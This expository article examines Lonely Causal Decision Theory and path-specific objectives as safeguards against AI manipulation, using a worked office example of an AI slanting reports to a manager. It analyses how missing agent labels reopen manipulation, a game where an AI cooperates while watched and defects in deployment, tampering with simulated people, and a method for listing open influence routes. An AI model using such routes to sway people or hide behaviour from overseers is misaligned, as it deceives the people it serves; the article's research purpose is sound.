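# Manipulation through agents that an AI's causal model labels as non-agents

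## Influence-severing rules and the agent labels they need

An influence-severing rule is a planning or training rule that removes chosen causal paths from an AI system's evaluation of its actions, so that acting through those paths adds nothing to an action's calculated value. AI safety researchers have proposed such rules to guard against manipulation. A system that plans as though its actions can't change a person's decisions has no incentive to manipulate them.

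The main example of an influence-severing rule is Lonely Causal Decision Theory (LCDT), which the alignment researchers Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021). Under LCDT, an AI decides as if its action had no effect on any other agent's decision or on its own later decisions. The rule covers only decisions that the AI's model of the world marks as decisions, so a person or a learning process has to mark them correctly.

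### A report, a manager and a payoff

A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables directly affect which. Suppose a company's AI system writes a report on a proposed project. A manager reads the report and decides whether to fund the project. The system gets a payoff that depends mostly on the manager's decision and a little on the report. The graph for this case has three nodes and three arrows: report → decision, decision → payoff, and report → payoff.

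The report and the manager's choice are decision nodes, since each represents an agent's choice. The payoff is a utility node, which represents the number the AI tries to make large. If the graph also had a node for next year's interest rate, that would be a chance node, since no agent chooses its value. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent can see when choosing.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) sets out the causal influence diagram, the version of these graphs that most of the safety literature uses. Theorists still work with it, for instance in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). In the diagrams of *Agent Incentives*, only the AI's own choice is a decision node. A human user appears as ordinary nodes for opinions and clicks, which is harmless for that paper's questions. LCDT needs the manager to have an agent label as well, a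 mark that identifies a node as an agent's decision.

Under causal decision theory, the theory that LCDT modifies, an agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. That is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the act makes them. Writing *a* for the report and *d* for the manager's decision:

EU(*a*) = Σ_*d* P(*d* | *a*) · U(*a*, *d*)

The probabilities are causal, meaning they measure what an act would bring about, not what it is merely a sign of. Nothing else in this graph affects both the report and the decision, so the ordinary conditional probability can be used here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the formula with a student who argues that studying is wasted effort because it is wasted if he is going to pass and wasted if he is going to fail. He wrongly holds the chance of passing fixed when studying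 would raise it.

In an invented example, the AI gets 10 if the manager funds the project and nothing otherwise, plus 1 if its report is plain and accurate. The manager funds the project with probability 0.3 after a plain report and 0.8 after a slanted one. The plain report has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 1 = 4 and the slanted one 0.8 × 10 = 8, so an ordinary causal decision-maker slants the report.

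### What counts as manipulation, and why planning invites it

There is no agreed definition of manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and adds that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence stops. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a manipulator as deliberately circumventing or degrading a person's capacity to reason, whereas rational persuasion supplies facts and arguments that have to survive the person's scrutiny. The paper counts deception as a type of manipulation, but treats coercion (restricting someone's options by force) and nudging (rearranging how the options appear) as separate. This section uses a similar working definition, in which manipulation is influencing a person's decision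 by getting around their reasoning instead of informing it.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the competing definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Influence-severing rules work only on incentives. They don't test whether a message is covert or harmful, and a good argument reaches the manager along the same arrow in the causal model as a slanted one.

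An instrumental control incentive is a reason for the AI to influence a variable because doing so raises its utility further along the graph. Everitt and colleagues test for one by asking whether expected utility would change if the AI could choose its effect on a variable X separately from its other effects. They prove that a graph with a single decision allows such an incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the AI's decision through X to a utility node.

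Their example is a recommender system that chooses posts to earn clicks. The posts change the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system has an incentive to change those opinions. For instance, it may show posts that stir strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

In the office graph, the path runs report → decision → payoff. Slanting the report raises the chance of funding by 0.5, which is worth 5 points, and loses only the 1-point accuracy bonus. This gives the AI an incentive to slant the report, even though nothing in the graph rewards dishonesty itself. An AI that plans through people will use whatever influences them with the least loss of reward, and sometimes that is manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system with little data or a short planning horizon may never find the strategy, so the incentive doesn't guarantee the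 behaviour.

A result from Akbulut and colleagues suggests that monitoring manipulative behaviour directly would be hard. In experiments with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, they found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could shift beliefs and behaviour on questions of policy, finance and health. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far it succeeded. Counting suspicious phrases would therefore be a poor way to measure actual influence, which is some argument for targeting the incentive to manipulate instead.

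Carroll and colleagues distinguish two ways to deal with a system's incentive to manipulate people. Designers can remove the incentive, for example by giving the system no actions that affect people. Or they can hide it by having the system optimise using a deliberately inaccurate causal model, in which its outputs do not affect certain parts of a person's state. LCDT takes the second approach, so the AI's report can still influence the manager, but the AI ignores that influence when it plans.

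### How an LCDT agent decides

The procedure has four steps.

1. Take the causal graph that the AI will use for this decision, with its agent labels.
2. Follow every path from the AI's action to any other labelled decision, and cut the last link, the arrow that enters that decision.
3. Fill the cut node with an average. The AI has a fixed prior over its own action, a set of probabilities for what it will do, and uses it to predict what the other agent will do.
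4. Choose the action with the highest expected utility in the altered graph.

The third step has a formula:

P′(*d*) = Σ_*a* prior(*a*) · P(*d* | *a*)

The left-hand side does not depend on the action the AI is considering. If the prior gives 0.6 to a plain report and 0.4 to a slanted one, the chance of funding is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5 whichever report the AI writes.

| Report | Chance of funding, ordinary reckoning | Expected payoff | Chance of funding, LCDT | Expected payoff |
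| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0.3 | 4 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Slanted | 0.8 | 8 | 0.5 | 5 |

So the LCDT agent writes the plain report. It reasons about the manager as the student reasoned about his exam, concluding that slanting the report is wasted effort whatever the manager is going to do. In the agent's case, this mistake is a deliberate part of LCDT's design.

The cut removes only the last arrow on the path. If the report reaches the manager by email, the AI still predicts that its action changes the email, but the arrow from the email to the manager is gone. Other arrows into her decision stay, so if she also looks at the budget, the AI still expects her to respond to it.

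Shimi and Hubinger admit that it is less clear how to obtain the prior, but argue that the prior makes no difference in their test problems. It can matter only where the AI affects some later node along a path with no agent on it, and another agent downstream of the AI also affects that node. The office graph meets both conditions, but with the payoffs above, the prior still doesn't affect the comparison between them. Raising the prior on slanting to 0.9 changes the two payoffs to 8.5 and 7.5, which still differ by 1.

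If the payoffs change so that a plain report adds 1 when the project goes ahead and loses 1 when it does not, the plain report beats the slanted one only when P′(fund) exceeds one half. With a prior of 0.6 on slanting, P′(fund) is 0.6 and the AI writes the plain report. With a prior of 0.2, P′(fund) is 0.4 and the AI writes the slanted one, though not to sway anyone. Koen Holtman, who works on related designs, noted in the comments on the LCDT post that the definition also leaves open whether the prior may take account of events before the decision. He saw this more as a setting for designers to tune than as a defect.

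The cuts apply only at the moment of decision, so the AI can still learn an accurate model in which its actions influence people. The altered graph can give odd predictions, though. Joe Collman, another commenter, imagined an LCDT agent deciding whether to burn a kite that someone is flying. If its prior gives burning a probability of 0.1, then even while it considers burning the kite, it must predict with probability 0.9 that the person will have a kite to steer afterwards. Collman called such a model incoherent. Hubinger accepted that it was odd but asked what harm that would do, given the use he had in mind.

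### What LCDT was for

Shimi and Hubinger worried about an AI that behaves well in training because it is being observed and misbehaves once deployed. They doubted that anyone could define deception well enough to forbid only deception, so they looked for a broader property that would exclude it. That property was a kind of myopia, a refusal to plan ahead that applies only to effects on agents.

One of their test problems is a game in which an agent passes through some training stages, where an overseer watches, and then some deployment stages, where nobody does. The agent cannot tell which stage it is in. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the game, while defecting in deployment earns 4. Cooperating earns nothing and leads to the next stage, if there is one.

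With one stage of each kind, an agent that cooperates with probability *p* has expected utility (1 − *p*) + 4*p*(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* − 4*p*², which is largest at *p* = 3/8. The agent does better by cooperating some of the time because it can't reach the unwatched stage otherwise. (The post gives a different figure for ordinary causal decision theory, a one-third chance of defecting, but under both figures the agent does not always defect.) An LCDT agent always defects. Because the link to the overseer is cut, nothing it does in training matters by its own calculation, so it considers only deployment, where defecting is the better choice.

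The intended result was an agent that always defects, because the overseer sees the defection. In the comments, Hubinger described the aim as an agent that defects in deployment if and only if it defects in training. For example, an LCDT agent that would delete itself to free up disk space would do so in training, where its developers could notice and correct the behavior. This is a guarantee only against concealment, and it doesn't help with situations that never came up in training.

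Collman still objected that an agent ignoring its effects on people will accept any amount of harm to them for a small gain in utility along some other path, so nearly every goal one might give it leads to bad outcomes. In response, Hubinger proposed giving it one particular goal, imitating HCH.

HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", an idealised system that Paul Christiano described in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in 2016). A man called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. To settle a hard conjecture, Hugh might identify three lemmas that would be enough and pass each one to a copy, who could split it further. Christiano considered this the best precise way he had to specify a person's "enlightened judgment", but said it had plenty of problems.

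HCH is an endless tree of people, which no one can run, so Hubinger wanted something to imitate it. In the discussion under *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), he explained that anything both safe to imitate and capable enough to compete would be too inefficient to run directly.

Imitating HCH is also compatible with LCDT. An imitator's utility depends on the difference between its own output and what HCH would output. HCH's output does not depend on the imitator's, so the imitator can match it without acting through any agent. LCDT therefore cuts no causal link that the task needs, and the AI keeps its full ability at the task.

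The exception is an imitator that can rewrite itself, including its internal model of HCH. An ordinary causal decision-maker would have a reason to edit the simulated people until they always gave the same easy answer. LCDT labels those people as decisions and cuts the links to them, which removes the reason to tamper. The choice of HCH also explains how Shimi and Hubinger could accept a serious limitation elsewhere, that an LCDT agent cannot even ask a person to open a door.

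Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the same discussion that far-sighted planning is part of the problem being solved, however the solver's parts work internally. Hubinger replied that an AI can do any amount of reasoning about distant consequences, provided its only goal is to produce the action HCH would. He granted that an imitator of something deceptive would itself deceive, that HCH is probably not capable enough for the hardest tasks, and that LCDT was a proof of concept. He doubted that the final answer would look much like LCDT, because LCDT has to specify what an "agent" is.

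### Path-specific objectives

A second rule of this kind does not need the concept of an agent. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) split the world into an ordinary state and a delicate state. The AI must not use the delicate state, such as a user's preferences, as a means to an end. A state is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate action on it can easily do harm.

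A path-specific objective scores an action by its effects along permitted paths only. The designer picks a default action and estimates how the delicate state would have developed under it, which the paper calls the state's natural distribution. The AI then works out the payoff of each candidate action with the delicate state held to that course:

value(*a*) = E[U(*a*, Z under the default action)]

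where Z is the delicate state. In the office graph, let the manager's decision be delicate and the plain report the default. Funding then has probability 0.3 for either report, and plain beats slanted by 4 to 3. LCDT gives the same figures if its prior puts all its weight on the plain report. In a graph this small the two calculations differ only in how they fill the gap, one with a chosen default and the other with an average over the AI's own possible actions.

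In the paper's toy example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can barge them into the river. An ordinary agent does this and collects 10. If the person's position is marked as delicate and held at "on the path", the short path is worth nothing, so the agent takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent does take the short path, because the rule only stops it from clearing the path itself.

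LCDT would handle this case differently. Being shoved into a river is not a decision, so if the graph represents the person's position as a chance node, the path has no decision node for LCDT to cut, and the agent shoves the person. LCDT keeps an agent from using people's choices as a means, but people can also be harmed in ways that don't involve their choices.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. They marked users' preferences as delicate and users' loyalty to the service as ordinary. Preferences drifted less than under normal training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random. Removing the incentive to influence a delicate state doesn't prevent side effects on it, so the method is safe only where that state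 is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability is hard to prove, and that deciding what is delicate is an ethical question as well as a technical one.

Later work has applied the same incentive test to other cuts. *MONA* (2025), a training method against multi-step reward hacking, removes the control incentive over all states after the next one. This cut is based on time and needs no agent labels.

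### Two ways to get a label wrong

In Shimi and Hubinger's test problems, the problem description supplies the agent labels. A working system would need to get them from a person or a learned model, and the boundaries between agents and everything else may not be clean. Holtman pointed out that a single node in a learned model might hold the state of vases, conveyor belts and people, in which case someone would have to split the node before it could be labeled.

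A false negative is an agent that the model labels as a non-agent, as when the office graph represents the manager as a chance node, like the interest rate. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that LCDT's guarantees don't hold in this case. A false positive is a non-agent that the model labels as an agent, as when the graph marks a spam filter between the AI and the manager as a decision-maker. The corresponding errors for path-specific objectives are failing to mark a delicate state and marking a robust one unnecessarily.

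Neither error stops the calculation. A causal model scores every candidate action whatever the labels are, as Holtman observed of LCDT's altered graphs, so an AI with a wrong label will keep producing plans with no sign that the label is wrong.

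## Working out what a missed agent does to the plan

An LCDT agent predicts labelled decisions with a fixed average and everything else with its ordinary causal model. The AI therefore models a manager without a label the same way it models the printer. It predicts how she will respond to each possible report and sends the one that works best.

The office example shows how much the label affects the AI's plan. From here on, the AI gets 10 if the manager approves the project and loses 1 if it slants the report. Earlier, it gained 1 for a plain and accurate report instead of losing 1 for a slanted one. The new version lowers every payoff by 1, so it doesn't change any choice. The manager still approves with probability 0.3 after an honest report and 0.8 after a slanted one. All the office figures in this section are illustrative.

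Suppose the AI's causal model labels the manager as an agent, and the AI's prior gives each report a probability of one half. The predicted chance of approval is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55 whichever report the AI writes, so the honest report scores 5.5 and the slanted one 4.5. Without the label, the honest report scores 10 × 0.3 = 3 and the slanted one 10 × 0.8 − 1 = 7, so the AI slants it.

The missing label shifts the comparison by 10 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 5 points, the value of influence over the manager. The AI without the label correctly predicts that an honest report earns 3 on average, whereas the AI with the correct label expects 5.5. Because losing the label makes the forecast more accurate, looking for bad predictions won't reveal the mistake.

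### Two managers, one of them missed

A model of an organisation is more likely to miss some of its people than all of them. Suppose two managers read the same report, each approval is worth 10, and both managers respond as before. A manager labelled as an agent adds 5.5 to the score of either report, while a missed manager adds 3 to the score of the honest report and 8 to that of the slanted one.

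| Managers missed | Honest report | Slanted, at a cost of 1 | Slanted, at a cost of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11 | 10 | 5 |
| One | 8.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Both | 6 | 15 | 10 |

The AI slants the report whenever 5 times the number of missed managers exceeds the penalty for slanting. If the penalty is 1, one missed manager is enough to make the AI slant the report. If the penalty is 6, the AI slants it only when both managers are missed, so labeling either one correctly keeps the report honest.

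The label doesn't fully protect the labelled manager, though. When the AI slants the report to win over the missed manager, the labelled one reads it too, and his real chance of approving rises to 0.8, even though the AI counts that effect as zero. He would be better off if the AI wrote each manager a separate report. At a cost of 1 per slanted report, it would slant hers and keep his honest.

### Whether the guarantee is lost or only weakened

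*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* says of LCDT that "all its guarantees disappear" if the AI doesn't know which nodes are agents' decisions. Koen Holtman was more hopeful in the comments. He thought "even a less-than-perfect identification" of those nodes would suppress some deceptive manipulation, which would make LCDT useful even with fairly opaque learned models.

Holtman's optimism makes sense given his own work. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes agents that find the best action in a deliberately altered model of the world and then perform it in the real one. Each alteration is meant to suppress a particular incentive, and Holtman uses the method to design a stop button, for example. If LCDT is another such alteration, it can be worth having even if it is incomplete. Holtman also said that LCDT was not a perfect safety tool.

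The example of the two managers supports both claims, because a guarantee has to hold whatever the payoffs are. With both labels in place, the AI gains nothing by slanting, however much an approval is worth and however gullible the managers are. With one label missing, whether it gains depends on the numbers. If slanting loses it 6 points and each approval is worth 10, the AI stays honest, as Holtman would expect. But if each approval is worth 20, influence over the missed manager is worth 10 points and the AI slants again. Someone relying on partial labels therefore has to know these numbers, which a guarantee would have made unnecessary.

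The strict view is too strong for some graphs, however. Suppose an assistant summarises the report, and the manager reads only the summary. If the model labels the manager as an agent but misses the assistant, LCDT cuts the arrow from the summary to the approval. The AI still predicts that slanting the report will change the summary, but it expects no effect on the approval. If the model labels the assistant but misses the manager, LCDT cuts the arrow from the report to the summary, and the AI again expects to gain nothing by slanting the report.

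Under the path test of Everitt and colleagues, the AI has an incentive to influence a missed agent only if a path through that agent to the payoff remains after the cuts. One label on each path is enough to remove the incentive. In the two-manager case, the missed manager has a path to the payoff that doesn't pass through her colleague. An assistant who could release funds on her own authority would also have such a path.

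Labelling some agents can be worse than labelling none, which Holtman's claim does not rule out. Suppose one of the two managers is careful, and approves with probability 0.8 after an honest report and 0.3 after a slanted one, while the other is as credulous as before. With no labels, slanting loses as much with the careful manager as it gains with the credulous one. It also reduces the AI's expected total by 1, so the AI stays honest, by 11 to 10. If only the careful manager is labelled, the AI's calculation fixes her probability of approval at 0.55. The AI then no longer expects slanting to make her less likely to approve, and slanting wins by 12.5 to 8.5.

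This combination is plausible, since whoever draws up the labels will probably think of auditors and overseers before they think of gullible people. It has one advantage that Shimi and Hubinger wanted, which is that an AI that slants reports in front of a careful manager gives itself away, and someone can correct it. But that helps only if the careful manager can act before the credulous one approves something important.

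Failing to label the overseer as an agent is worse. In Shimi and Hubinger's game with training and deployment stages, the arrow from the AI's action to the overseer then stays in place, so the AI again has a reason to cooperate until nobody is watching.

A missed agent can also make the AI's prior over its own action matter. Suppose the project pays 10 only if both managers approve, they decide independently after reading the report, and the model labels only one of them as an agent. Slanting the report raises the missed manager's chance of approving by 0.5, but this helps only if the labelled manager also approves. If the AI's prior on slanting is 0.5, it predicts that the labelled manager will approve with probability 0.55, so slanting gains 10 × 0.55 × 0.5 = 2.75. If the prior is 0.9, that probability is 0.75 and the gain is 3.75. If slanting costs 3, the AI slants the report with the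 0.9 prior but not with the 0.5 prior. A designer who suspects that some labels are missing therefore can't ignore the prior.

### How people drop out of the model

Shimi and Hubinger's example of a missed agent is a person whom the AI models in such mechanical detail that no single component is an agent. They accept that LCDT would then be "fine with being deceptive".

The AI's model could instead split the manager's decision into two nodes, excitement and signature. An honest report excites her with probability 0.25 and a slanted one with probability 0.875. She signs with probability 0.9 if she is excited and 0.1 if she isn't. The chance of a signature is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3 after an honest report and 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8 after a slanted one. These are the same probabilities as before, but neither node looks like somebody making a decision. If neither gets an agent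 label, the AI scores the honest report at 3 and the slanted one at 7, so it slants the report. It also has a more detailed account of how the slant works, which could help it slant more effectively.

A commenter on the LCDT post imagined an AI reasoning that it could never influence an agent, but that it had found some inputs to biological neural networks that would produce the results it wanted. Similarly, the commenter suggested, an AI that concludes it can't influence its future self might still change a few logic gates in a processor. LCDT also relies on labels for the AI's own later decisions, so a fine-grained model of the AI's hardware can remove the protection against self-modification.

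This would be hard to avoid by keeping models of people simple. In the same discussion, one of LCDT's authors expected that a competitive LCDT agent would have to model a person at a lower level than a single probability distribution. The author wanted an AI that knows it has split an agent into parts and still treats the whole as beyond its influence.

Labelling only the last part, the signature, would partly protect the manager. LCDT would cut the arrow from excitement to signature, so slanting the report would no longer appear to raise the chance of approval. But suppose an excited manager also recommends the AI to other departments, which is worth 4 points to it. Slanting raises the chance of excitement by 0.625, which is worth 2.5 points, and loses the AI 1 point. The AI therefore slants the report to excite her, even though her signature is labelled. To protect the whole person, LCDT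 has to cut the arrows that enter any part of her.

A causal model can also miss an agent by including it in a node that is too large, like Holtman's node for vases, conveyor belts and people. Such nodes are common. Holtman uses a basic agent diagram with one node per time step for the whole state of the environment, including the AI's own sensors and actuators. Without a label on that node, the AI plans through everyone in it, but with one, the AI predicts the same next state whatever it does and so has no reason to prefer any action.

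Splitting the node is easy on paper. If *d* is the manager's decision and *m* is the state of the machines, then

P(*d*, *m* | *a*) = P(*m* | *a*) · P(*d* | *m*, *a*)

for any action *a*. The same rule also allows a split that starts with *d*, so the formula doesn't show whether the machines affect the manager or the manager affects the machines. LCDT needs to know this, because it has to cut the arrows that enter her decision. In a learned model there is a further difficulty, since the state may be a long list of numbers with no entry that corresponds to the manager, and someone has to work out which combination of them does.

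### Simulated people in an opaque block

An opaque block, a single function whose contents nobody has examined, may contain people. Joe Collman pointed out that an LCDT agent imitating HCH, the tree of simulated people, could have a causal model as simple as data → HCH function → action. He asked why a model that may represent one person as a black box could not represent the whole of HCH the same way.

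If the block has no label, the AI regains a reason to tamper with the people inside. In the simplest imitation problem in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a human chooses one action with probability 1/4 and another with probability 3/4, and the AI scores 1 for making the same choice. Without tampering, the AI does best by picking the likelier action, which scores 3/4 on average. If the human is instead a simulation in an unlabelled block that the AI can edit, the AI can raise its score to 1 by making the simulated person always choose the same action.

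Imitating HCH also creates a reason to represent people without agent labels. Collman argued that an LCDT agent would need to adjust its simulation to run it efficiently, but that the agent would misjudge the effects of those adjustments if the simulation contained labelled agents. Hubinger considered this a real concern and replied that LCDT would try to simulate HCH by entirely non-agentic means. He thought this might be safer than running agents inside the AI, but wasn't sure it could be done efficiently.

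Collman answered that if a collection of non-agentic nodes can represent a simulated person, one can also represent a real person. Representing people this way can't make it acceptable for LCDT to influence them. This is a strong objection because Hubinger's intended use of LCDT may depend on the kind of representation that makes it fail elsewhere.

Hubinger thought the core problem was knowing when to label the AI's internal computations as agents. He hoped that finite factored sets, a newer mathematical framework for splitting a model into parts, would help. Collman agreed that they might fix problems that come only from the choice of representation, but he thought some of his worries had deeper causes. For example, an adjustment to the simulation might turn a useful non-agent into an agent as a side effect, so labels that were correct before the AI acted would be out of date.

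### When the members have labels and the group does not

A model can label every member of a committee as an agent and still miss one, because the committee's joint decision may be a separate node. This often does no harm. If the AI can affect the outcome only by persuading members, LCDT cuts the arrows into their votes, so the AI gains nothing by persuading them.

A missing label on the joint decision matters if the AI can change how the votes combine. Suppose three managers vote independently, and LCDT fixes each one's chance of approval at 0.55. Under majority rule the project passes with probability 0.575. If one vote in favour were enough, it would pass with probability 1 − 0.45³ = 0.909. With a payoff of 10, changing the voting rule is worth about 3.3 points to the AI, even though all three managers are correctly labelled as agents. An AI that runs the voting software might be able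 to change the rule without asking anyone. If the joint decision were labelled as an agent too, LCDT would also cut the arrow from the voting rule, and the AI would see no gain in changing it.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a behavioural test, which is to label a group as an agent if doing so predicts what the group will do. The simple model with the group as one agent has to match the detailed model of its members, both when no one intervenes and after someone does.

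Jørgensen and colleagues' main example of a joint agent is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic tries to predict the reward that each action will bring, and the actor tries to choose the action the critic rates highest. Neither has the reward as its goal, but the researchers prove that in a simple one-step case the pair can be described exactly as one agent that maximises reward. You could not learn this from a list of the members' goals. *Discovering Agents* (2022) uses the same system to demonstrate that a diagram that doesn't label the actor as an agent shows the wrong incentives, while a coarser diagram with a single combined agent shows the right ones.

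Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed individual citizens' preferences, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might, and tried to predict the results with a model in which each country was a single agent. Their baseline was a forecast that ignored the changes.

When each country adopted its citizens' median preference, the single-agent model's error was 88.6% smaller than the baseline's. Under a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which uses payments to make honest voting worthwhile, it was 95% smaller. The second result is less informative because the citizens' preferences then add up to a national preference of exactly the form the model assumed. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for the whole country, the error was 9.3% larger than the baseline's, because the single-agent model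 couldn't predict who would be chosen.

So whether a group needs a label can depend on its voting rule as well as its membership. A common goal isn't enough to make a group behave as one agent. In another of their examples, two agents share a payoff of 1 if both choose option 0, 2 if both choose option 1, and 0 if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would always choose option 1 twice. Two separate agents can get stuck at option 0 because neither gains by switching alone, in which case a single-agent model predicts the wrong choices. But if each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice, the pair behaves as one agent.

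### Respecting an agent at any level of description

A person modelled in fine detail and an unlabelled committee would both be visible as agents in a different description of the same system. In 2021, a participant in a training programme for alignment researchers, mentored by Hubinger, wrote a commentary on LCDT. It suggested, as a patch, that if something counts as an agent at any level of description, the AI should not act through it at any other level.

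Where the AI's model splits the manager into two nodes, her excitement and her signature, the AI would also keep a coarser model in which she is a single node labeled as an agent. It would then cut the arrows into both of the smaller nodes, which also closes the route through her excitement. For the committee, it would cut the arrows into the joint decision because a coarser model shows the committee as an agent.

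The patch needs a record of which nodes in the detailed model make up each node in the coarse model. The framework of Jørgensen and colleagues includes such a record, called a variable alignment. The sets of detailed nodes it assigns to different coarse nodes can't overlap, so if a manager sits on two committees, each committee would need a separate coarse model. Their paper doesn't discuss LCDT, and using an alignment to place LCDT's cuts would be a new application.

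Someone also has to find the coarse models. Shimi and Hubinger hoped that a capable AI would form the concept of an agent by default, since large language models have to reproduce many texts that rely on it. They also suggested training the AI to imitate how humans attribute agency, because humans tend to see too many agents rather than too few. That could supply a coarse model that includes the manager, but the AI would still need to connect it to the detailed model it plans with.

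It would help to know when the search for agents can stop. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a result that rules out some candidates. It concerns mechanism variables, which describe how a node responds to its causes, as opposed to the value the node takes. Suppose the coarse model is a faithful abstraction of the detailed one and can reproduce all its settings from below. If none of the parts ever changes its way of responding, and the coarse model keeps every distinction among the inputs to the combined node, then the combined node isn't an agent in any interesting sense. (The qualification is there because anything can count as an agent whose goal is satisfied by every outcome.)

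This would clear a stack of fixed filing rules, for example. It helps less with people, because coarse models usually summarise their inputs. A summary such as "the report was favourable" merges many reports, so the theorem no longer applies, even if every part of the detailed model responds in a fixed way.

The commentary's more serious objection to its own patch was that training may favour AIs whose descriptions contain no agents. The patch requires the AI to respect every agent that appears in its descriptions, so an AI with no agents in its descriptions can act through more of the world. The commentary left this as an open problem.

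In the office example, an AI that labels the manager as an agent writes honest reports and scores 3 on average, while an AI that doesn't slants them and scores 7. If training reinforces whatever scores higher, it favours leaving the manager unlabelled by 4 points per report, even if the AI never plans this. LCDT removes the AI's own reason to modify itself, but the training process that shapes its causal model doesn't follow LCDT.

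The pressure to leave people unlabelled as agents depends on how the AI is trained. Training a causal model only on prediction errors doesn't reward leaving people unlabelled, because LCDT makes its cuts only when the AI decides, so the model predicts equally well with or without the labels. An AI rewarded for imitating HCH also has less to gain from influencing people, as long as it can't edit the simulation. The danger is greatest when the AI's reward depends on other people's decisions and also shapes its model of the world.

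The commentary also raised the concern that errors in a distorted causal model might cancel out LCDT's deliberately wrong predictions, so that training rewards the distortion. It suggested checking the model for accuracy, or rewarding accuracy as well. This might catch a model that misdescribes the manager. It would miss one that splits her into separate nodes for excitement and signature, because that model predicts her approval correctly, so a check for missing agents would have to test for agency directly.

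## Tracing influence through documents, tools and surroundings

An AI usually acts on people through documents, tools, devices and other parts of their surroundings. It can't get around LCDT by writing things down if the person who reads the document is labeled as an agent, even though the document itself isn't an agent and needs no agent label.

Suppose the AI saves its report in a shared folder, and the manager reads it there before she decides. The causal path is AI's choice → document → approval → payoff. As in the earlier email example, LCDT cuts the arrow from the document to the approval. With the earlier office figures and a prior of one half on each report, the honest report still scores higher, 5.5 to 4.5.

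A rule that cuts only direct arrows from the AI to a person would not block this route. The graph has no such arrow, so the AI would still score the honest report at 3 and the slanted one at 7. The rule's effect would also depend on how much detail the graph has. Adding the screen or the mail server as a node turns a direct arrow into an indirect one, and with enough detail no direct arrows are left to cut.

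Path-specific objectives also remove the incentive to manipulate a person through documents. In their proof that the method removes the incentive to control the delicate state, Farquhar and colleagues delete the arrows that enter it both from the ordinary state and directly from the AI's actions. If they had deleted only the arrows from the actions, the AI could still have changed an ordinary object, such as a document, that would change the person a step later.

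A designer could also cut the first link in the chain. In the comments on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Koen Holtman pointed out that LCDT breaks the last link in any chain to a human decision, while counterfactual oracles, a design for question-answering AIs, can be said to break the first. In the office graph, the first link is the arrow from the AI's choice to the document. With that link cut, the AI plans as though it had no effect on the document, so it has no reason to slant the report. It also has no reason to keep the document within the page limit, though it would still have one if the designer cut the last link instead.

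### Listing the routes

Someone who has a causal graph with agent labels can find the routes that LCDT leaves open in five steps.

1. Give every mediating object its own node, and note what sets its value.
2. Start at the AI's action and follow the arrows forward, writing down each route that ends at a payoff.
3. Strike out every route that enters a labelled decision, including the AI's own later decisions.
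4. For each remaining route, work out what the AI would gain by using it.
5. Check where a labelled decision feeds into an open route from the side, since the AI may be able to change what that decision brings about.

The third step works because one agent label on a route is enough to close it, not counting the AI's action itself.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) provides the reason for starting at the AI's action. Under an older test, an agent had an incentive to control a variable if it would gain from doing so, whether or not it could. By that test, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way to do this. Carey and colleagues count only variables that lie between the decision and the payoff. In their example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online. Her decision can affect attendance,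 and so test results. Student illness also affects attendance, but her decision doesn't affect illness, so she has no incentive to control it.

Such a path shows only that some choice of numbers would produce an incentive, so the fourth step is needed to find out whether an open route is a real problem. Measuring a route's value means giving the nodes on it the values they would have under a different action, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the payoffs.

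Listing every route soon becomes impractical. If an influence passes through ten stages with two objects at each, and every object affects both objects at the next stage, there are 1,024 routes. It is easier to delete the arrows that LCDT cuts, then mark every node the AI's action can still reach and, separately, every node that can still reach a payoff. Any node with both marks is on an open route.

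An imaginary office AI's causal model labels the manager as an agent but does not label a clerk who works behind a purchasing tool.

| Route from the AI's action to its payoff | Under LCDT | If only direct arrows are cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoken advice → manager's approval | closed | closed |
| Shared document → manager's approval | closed | open |
| Settings of the approval form → what "approve" triggers | open | open |
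| Report → manager's confidence, estimated by a sensor | open | open |
| Request → purchasing tool with the clerk inside | open | open |

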